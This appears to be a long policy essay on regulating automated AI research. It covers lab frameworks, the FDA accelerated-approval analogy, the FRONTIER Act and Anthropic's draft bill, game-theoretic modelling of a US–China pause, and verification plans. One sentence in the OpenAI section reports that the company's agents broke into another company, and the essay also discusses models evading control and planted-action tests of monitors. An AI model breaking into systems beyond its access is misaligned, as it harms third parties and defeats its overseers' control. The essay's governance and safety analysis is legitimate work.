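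The ambiguity became a legal problem in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it said had helped build itself, and rated the model below High for self-improvement. Within 24 hours, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that the release had violated California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* takes no side on the allegation because its writer, policy analyst Dean Ball, was advising on a related report. Ball complains that nobody trusted by both sides could settle what the framework meant, so people argued about it online.

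By November OpenAI had an automated research intern, and its agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday. It seems to have the assistant that its framework describes under High, though the company itself decides when to classify it that way. OpenAI has followed its framework even when this was a real inconvenience, as when it restricted Astra in August, but its agents had already broken into another company by then.

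Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 with two thresholds for automated research. The lower covered models that could significantly accelerate research in a leading laboratory, and the higher covered models that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. In February 2025 the company gave progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of significant acceleration, and reworded the higher threshold to cover models that could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at a similar cost. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended safety reviews to large deployments inside the company, which matter most for automated research. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the research thresholds.

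All three companies have therefore kept written thresholds and made at least part of their response depend on what rivals do. They have good commercial reasons for this and some good safety reasons. But a promise that weakens under competition is weakest when automated research starts to give someone a lead, which is also when the promise is needed.

### Provisional approval of drugs

Drug regulators have decades of practice at withdrawing provisional permissions. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

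Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in the medical journal JAMA, followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years.

| Result | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. Over the decade the researchers studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. That is a large improvement, but 3.6 years would still be far too slow for automated AI research.

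Confirmatory trials are often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals for all diseases since the programme began. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and for 35 of those, a trial was past its planned completion date.

Doctors could prescribe Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, for about four years after it failed its confirmatory trial, because the approval continued until the FDA had won its case for withdrawal. The FDA approved the drug in 2011, and in 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested it. The hearing took place two years later, and the approval ended in April 2023.

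In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and to set enrolment targets and milestones. Companies must report progress every six months, and a company that does not pursue the trial diligently breaks the law. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a faster procedure, which still gives the company an explanation, a meeting, a written appeal and a chance to have outside advisers consulted, and lets the public comment.

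It is too early to say how much time the reform will save, but it is a good starting point for AI because it makes a company begin collecting the decisive evidence before it has revenue to protect. The reform did not change the default that an approval lasts until somebody withdraws it. The European Union's equivalent, the conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it.

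### Five ways to bind the decision

Any of five arrangements could be used to make sure a trigger for automated AI research is acted on. The table's examples include Illinois law for outside audit, the four-stage permission for automatic expiry, the FRONTIER Act for an agency's power to suspend, and Anthropic's draft federal bill for a court order.

| Arrangement | Who reads the signpost | Who decides | How fast | Who must prove the case | How a wrongful pause ends |
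|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | Company staff | Executives or the board | The same day, if they want to | Nobody | The company changes its mind |
| Outside audit | An auditor the company pays | The company, with penalties if it breaks its own framework | Once a year, from 2028 | The state, if it seeks a penalty | The audit cannot impose one |
| Automatic expiry | The regulator, from the company's evidence | The regulator; silence means stop | On a date fixed in advance | The company | Renewal, or one 30-day extension |
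| Agency suspension | A licensed verifier | The Secretary of Commerce | Within days | The Secretary | A hearing, a lapse date, then a court |
| Court order | A registered evaluator | A federal judge | As fast as the court moves | The Commerce Department | The judge can refuse before it starts |

Leaving the decision to the company is the fastest and best-informed way to act on a trigger, and OpenAI's two-week pause in July shows that companies sometimes do pause. However, the people who decide also lose the most by stopping.

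An audit makes it harder to ignore a trigger quietly. Ball compares the current situation to a stock market in which companies must publish accounts but nobody checks them. Ball favours private verifiers under federal oversight. For comparison, Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Ball says such a system could fail if the industry captured the verifiers, the cost kept out new companies, or the work became box-ticking.

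The Illinois audit has two further limits as a response to a trigger. It is annual, so an auditor might arrive many months after the reading changed, and it judges the company against a framework the company wrote. California will also have a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that neither of the AI bills the state's governor had just signed requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

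Expiry reverses the position that protected Makena, because the research stops unless an official renews the permission. Neither federal proposal gives permission this form.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill in committee. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

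The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Act defines "imminent" as present or impending.

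The act sets deadlines for most of the steps that follow. If the Secretary acts on the day of the referral and everyone else uses all the time allowed, the sequence is as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The verifier tells the Secretary, who issues a provisional order |
| 13 | The company's last chance to request a hearing |
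| 43 | The Secretary must decide the hearing |
| 47 | The last day to replace the provisional order with a final one |
| 137 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. A company can also ask for release at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. These provisions set a rule for when a pause ends, which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter left out. The order also covers models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs after the order arrives, so a company could not avoid the suspension by passing the suspended model's abilities to a new one.

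As part of a pathway, though, the power has two gaps. The Secretary can use it only when harm is imminent, so a company whose agents had doubled the pace of research would not trigger it on that ground alone. Even when harm is imminent, the Secretary "may" act but does not have to. The act allows the Secretary to publish methods for judging the danger, and requires an assessment by those methods before a final order. The Secretary could use this provision to adopt signposts such as the planted-action test. Congress could narrow the second gap further by requiring the Secretary to answer each referral within a week and give written reasons for any decision not to act.

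The act also lets the restriction expire, whereas under the four-stage permission it is the permission that expires. If officials are distracted and do not act on day 137, the research resumes. That is a sensible protection for companies when the order rests on a hurried judgement, but less sensible if the verifier's concern is still unresolved.

Verifiers would have reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences if models they had cleared turned out to be poorly controlled. The act protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence is the main thing they have to lose. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's limits on state law target statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, so the Illinois audit may never begin if the bill passes in this form.

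### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill that Politico published in October gives that authority to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage match California's. Those thresholds, and the 72 hours evaluators would have to report an imminent risk, are the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

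The main difference comes after the report arrives. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

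Evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such audits would also weaken the court stage, because the department would probably have to build its case on what those evaluators had seen.

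Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could make the requirements stricter. This is a problem for an adaptive pathway, which needs rules that can change as its signposts become less useful.

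Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it cannot be so high that nobody ever does (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the work stops before the case is argued. Mowshowitz thinks AI needs the same sequence because some mistakes with it are permanent.

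The standard of proof matters as much as the speed. In the earlier example, a missed alarm did nine times as much harm as a false one, so a response was justified once the chance of real danger reached 10%. A judge who required danger to be more likely than not would refuse every case between 10% and 50%. The draft's emphasis on harm to the developer would push judges further toward refusing.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The dispute over who may order a pause has continued elsewhere. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources saw a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and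 John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic then put the bill on hold. Anthropic objected, among other things, to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models.

### When officials misuse the power

Anthropic has a motive for preferring judges, and some of its experience supports the preference. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Next Web's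 *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was also in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the government was right about the danger in June, because it did not have to publish a finding, hold a hearing or say what would end the restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require all three for a final order, along with notice to Congress within three days of any order. It would also become the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would be an improvement for both companies and the public. An official could still try to get round the Act by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

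The act's safeguards are weaker in the first few weeks. The same Secretary issues the provisional order and rules on the company's objection to it. The Secretary must consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. No court can intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims, and a judge can then overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company just before a product launch or a share sale could do so for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary could not repeat this indefinitely, because a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

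A better compromise would let the agency stop the research immediately but require a judge to review the order within about two weeks. The agents would stay stopped until the judge had the evidence, and the company would lose two weeks if the government was wrong. The judge would need technical advisers whom neither side had chosen.

No review procedure deals well with threats. An official who can suspend a model may be able to get a favour just by mentioning suspension, and a company that gives in has no order to appeal. Mowshowitz, who wants a strong power to halt models, also takes this abuse seriously. Automatic expiry gives officials the same opportunity each time a renewal comes due. Published conditions for renewal help, because a company that has plainly met them can challenge the official to carry out the threat. The regulator could also be required to record every contact with a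 company about a possible suspension and give the record to an inspector general outside its control.

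## When rivals do not follow the same path

A regulator may be able to stop every company in its own country but have no power over developers abroad. A foreign AI developer may see a pause as a chance to catch up, and may spend more to do so. Flood planners don't have this problem, because the sea rises no faster if London delays replacing its barrier. The regulator therefore has to consider how developers elsewhere will respond before it sets a trigger.

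### Losing a lead or spending it

Critics usually object that staged permission in one country will let another take the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If American companies slow down at each trigger and Chinese companies do not, the most capable systems will eventually belong to a country that the permission does not bind. The danger will remain, and the cautious country will have less influence over it. Even people who want caution take this objection seriously. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead while it slows down, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules.

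Companies within a country also hesitate to slow down alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. National permitting can resolve it by putting every company under the same limits, but governments then face the same dilemma with each other.

The reply is that a country can use its lead to proceed more cautiously. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. If China were about to overtake, American companies could speed up again. The project adds that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. Using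 a slowdown to improve security might leave the United States further ahead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US lead consists of, how large it is and how long it would last. A regulator needs these answers before it can use the lead. It also has to plan across stages, because if companies use up the whole lead on a long pause at Stage 2, they will have none left for Stage 4, when they may need it more.

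### How a follower catches up

The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. One country leads, and a follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. It is 10.6% in the main version of the model, where diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

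Diffusion fades as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. In a simpler version with constant research speed, suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13% of what remains. It starts at about 16 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. When 50 points remain, its speed is down to 10 points a month, and near the end it is little more than 3. The time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

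catch-up time = ln(1 + *δ* × gap ÷ own research) ÷ *δ*

or about 12 months with these numbers. That is twice the original lead, which supports the claim that a leader has some room for caution.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping has even more leeway. In the main version, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader can stay ahead by matching that speed, which takes only 0.86% of its computing power instead of the usual 50%. But it would then have almost no time to respond if the follower did better than expected.

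### Why a pause gets harder to police

If both countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research, the gap between their models stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's other model, each country could do research four times as fast after two years.

If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 12, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74. The gap between the two countries' best models would have looked the same throughout, so it is a misleading signpost. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

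### What holds an agreement together

The model gives each country a value for every outcome, before the cost of monitoring.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and nobody responds in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they complied. Monitoring changes this because a country caught cheating in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

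The inspectors must have that 32% chance before the follower catches up. As catch-up time shrinks, they have to search harder, and both countries have to pay more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Cooperation is therefore possible only while

cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ gain from cooperating

At the start, sufficient monitoring costs each country 0.86. By month 18 it costs 1.46, which leaves cooperation barely better than racing. Both countries begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. By month 24, sufficient monitoring costs each country 1.80.

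A planner would call the follower's catch-up time the signpost and 6.89 months the failure threshold. If the leader would need two months to restart its research, that lead time raises the required catch-up time to 8.89 months, and cooperation fails at month 10.9.

| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
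| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Matching safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to stay in it. The figure for cheaper monitoring is the upper limit of the model's range, because after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

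A 32% chance of detection deters only a government that gives its interests the same weights used in the model. A government that cheats anyway escapes detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2 by the same formulas, more than three times the value of cooperation. Cheap monitoring is therefore even more important than it appears from the table.

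### How much of the model is assumed

These dates depend on judgements and assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Several inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project, including the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. Gan assumed the growth of computing power, and chose the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The 81% share for diffusion comes from fitting the model to these inputs, and nobody has measured it.

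The chosen values also make a race less dangerous than it is in the model's own simulations. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while the simulations give 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from cheating. Safety research gradually makes restarting a believable threat, which allows cooperation, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

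The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it to attack.

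The finding that response time shrinks is more believable than any of the dates. Response time shrinks because computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, and it shrank in every variation Gan tried that gave the countries any time to respond.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

The model's most awkward result for a staged permission comes when the leader restrains itself while the follower races. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. The first column of results is for the case where the danger from both countries ends once either one builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then defend everyone. The second is for the case where each country remains dangerous until it builds such AI itself.

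| Policy | If the first to finish ends the danger | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

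If the follower is ignored, the risk cap reduces the danger from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule reduces it to 68%. But both slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer. A fixed limit on research computing spreads the delay more evenly.

The four-stage permission also puts its tightest limits at the end, so it may share this weakness. The AI Futures Project prefers late slowdowns, because by then more capable AI can help with safety research and haste is more dangerous. Late caution makes more sense when the rival is under similar limits, and early caution makes more sense when the rival is racing.

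A regulator could prepare two versions of Stages 3 and 4, one for each case, and choose between them by the rival's estimated catch-up time. This would resemble the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when competitors do, so someone other than the companies would have to make the estimate. That would require more information on foreign AI development, which the Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse. A single estimate may still miss a lot, since Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

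The leader can also try to slow the follower. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so protecting models against theft gives the leader more time as well as making the permission easier to reverse. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for the same purpose. But a follower that expects to lose a race has less to gain from the agreement. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the last month of cooperation is 10.8 instead of 18.9. Measures that widen the lead may therefore give the leader more time to be cautious but make an agreement with the follower harder to keep.

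### Plan A

The most detailed international pathway is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They continue development under joint rules, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. Even on the slower path, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

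Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows, and that neither country has a large undeclared one. For the first check, each side would declare its computing power, auditors would examine the data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. The project also suggests devices that monitor network traffic, and hardware changes that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers have yet to make much of this equipment robust enough to withstand tampering by a government.

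The second job, detecting covert projects, is harder. Inspectors would count chips and look for hidden facilities, and both countries would publish all their AI research, which would make unexplained progress easier to notice. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that if researchers publish a much more efficient way to train AI, a dangerous system might run on modest hardware that no inspector would find. Another reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and that Plan A does try to slow the rest. The first reader wanted governments to restrict publication instead. That would weaken one of the plan's main ways of detecting cheating, so the choice depends on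 whether hidden data centres or efficient algorithms are the greater danger.

If the deal collapsed, both countries could race with the chips they had accumulated during the pause. The same accumulation shortens the response time in Gan's model, where none of the examples sustains cooperation for nearly as long as Plan A's five-year pause. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to ensure that neither side could keep its computing power for such a race. A third reader suggested limiting the supply of computing power, which would slow the accumulation directly but leave fewer chips for customers and safety research.

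### What governments have signed

No government has agreed to anything as demanding as Plan A. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, goes further than any other statement by a large group. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last of these is a partial trigger, but the text specifies no threshold and no action beyond a meeting.

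*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries among the signatories. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

France led a smaller effort in November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China were again absent, as were Google and Meta.

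Later that month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain will at least be negotiating with the two countries that Plan A needs.

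Rivals may also deal with each other directly. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported in September 2026 that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation.

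Verification tools take time to develop, so governments have reason to start work before they agree on limits. The Institute for Progress proposes test sites for monitoring hardware, prizes for better designs, and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. The AI Futures Project warns that if rival governments have none of this ready when they decide to pause, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it has paused. That would interrupt ordinary AI services as well as research, and few governments would agree to it without an emergency.

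## Choosing between a pathway, a ban and a one-time licence

A government that cannot yet verify whether a rival has paused its research must still decide what to allow at home. It could limit self-improving AI immediately, leave companies alone, license the research once companies prove it safe, or spend the next few years learning how to regulate it. A staged pathway is worth the effort only if it is better than all four of these options.

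### Limit it now

The Future of Life Institute wants immediate limits. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries called for control of frontier AI. Afterwards, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), urged governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants governments to invest in verification hardware so that the United States and China can reach a deal later.

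The case for limiting automated AI research is that a government can lift a limit that proves unnecessary, losing some years of progress, but may be unable to undo the harm if it allows research that proves dangerous. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, warns that research speeds up as AI does more of it, and says full autonomy is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

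It is unclear what the limit would forbid. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Some companies count any contribution AI makes to improving models as self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. A ban based on the first definition would outlaw ordinary programming at every leading AI company, but one based on the second might forbid nothing that anyone does yet.

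### Leave development free

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing law and helps industry set voluntary standards. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, also prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard says he wants to open AI self-improvement to as many people as possible, so that no single company gains too much power.

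The best evidence for this position comes from past regulation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) does not take this position, but it accepts that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. It also compares the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet with its 1992 law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

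One objection to relying on the market and existing law is that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably powerful, some regulation is unavoidable, so this position assumes that AI won't become that powerful. Existing law also works mainly after harm has occurred. The prospect of lawsuits makes companies careful, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

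### License it once

Some people would treat AI like a new medicine and let a company develop a system only after proving it safe. Winter and Bullock, who oppose this, associate it with the precautionary principle, which requires anyone proposing a risky activity to show first that it is not dangerous. The company would have to produce its evidence before it had revenue to protect. Officials would decide only once, so nobody could press them to weaken the decision at later renewals, and a company that passed could invest with confidence.

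Unlike a drug licence, which covers a fixed molecule, a licence for automated research would cover work that changes every few months and systems that do not yet exist at the time of the decision. At Anthropic, AI's share of research grew so fast in 2026 that safety evidence from March would have been of little use by August.

The United States came close to licensing AI models by accident in June 2026. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Dean Ball argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory approval process, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

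### Build capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality, which means avoiding heavy rules for now while building the government's ability to regulate later. They start from four assumptions: AI may transform society within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, its military uses mean it will need some oversight, and governments take years to prepare to provide it. They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

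The money would go to testing models, hiring specialists and securing model weights. Companies would have to file confidential reports, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock distrust rigid rules and would let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition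 occurs.

This is close to a pathway. The main difference is that they would hold back most binding rules until the need for them becomes clear. Some of their own evidence counts against waiting. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and that governments which start building capacity once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. Waiting until then to create the legal power to stop research would probably be too late as well. Without that power, even a government with excellent information could see a signpost reach its trigger but could not stop the research.

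Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because officials may abuse them. That risk is a good reason to keep an emergency power narrow and publish the conditions that trigger it, but a weaker reason to have none ready.

### Set the stages in advance

Nobody prominent has proposed a complete staged pathway for automated research, but several people support large parts of one. The Institute for Progress's if-then plan comes closest. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan alongside 23 policy recommendations. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that these recommendations would give countries more options as powerful systems develop. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed law would block the training or use of models that passed capability thresholds without matching gains in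 safety. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless a less cautious rival would overtake it.

An adaptive pathway is attractive because its restrictions depend on what happens. Fist and colleagues think people disagree about pacing partly because they predict different amounts of automation, so concrete thresholds might let them compromise.

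A plan made in advance may also prevent a worse one made in a panic. Fist and Khan give the example of a proposed ban on new AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from everyone else. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing eventually, and to adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first.

### Can officials write good standards?

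Ball doubts that officials can yet set good standards for frontier AI. In February, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that their attempts would probably make companies' safety practices worse, and that more advanced AI would change which standards were possible and desirable. Ball therefore called trusting the companies "the best option on the table", with independent private bodies to check that they kept their word. Ball also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, of a fear that regulation would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the world its supporters wanted to avoid.

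This is a strong argument against a detailed engineering code, but a pathway mostly requires officials to specify results. An official can demand that a company catch 95% of planted dangerous actions without knowing how to build a monitor. Because each permission expires, the regulator can also correct a bad standard at the next renewal without waiting for Congress.

The alternative has also changed since February. By June, on Ball's own account, officials were restricting models without following any written standard. Ball's remedy, as SmarterX describes it, was to regulate companies instead of models, with government-certified auditors checking each company against its own safety framework. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already argued for regulating large developers this way. This approach would suit automated research, much of which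 happens before there is a finished model to license. But the leading companies have loosened their frameworks or made them depend on what rivals do, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with a framework that no longer required it to stop.

Ball's doubt is hardest to answer for the last stage of a permission. Nobody yet knows what test result would show that agents can safely design their successor, so an official who had to set a threshold would be guessing.

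### What 25 researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

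They were split over red lines, limits that should set off a big response from developers or governments. One called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought a line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Almost all favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds.

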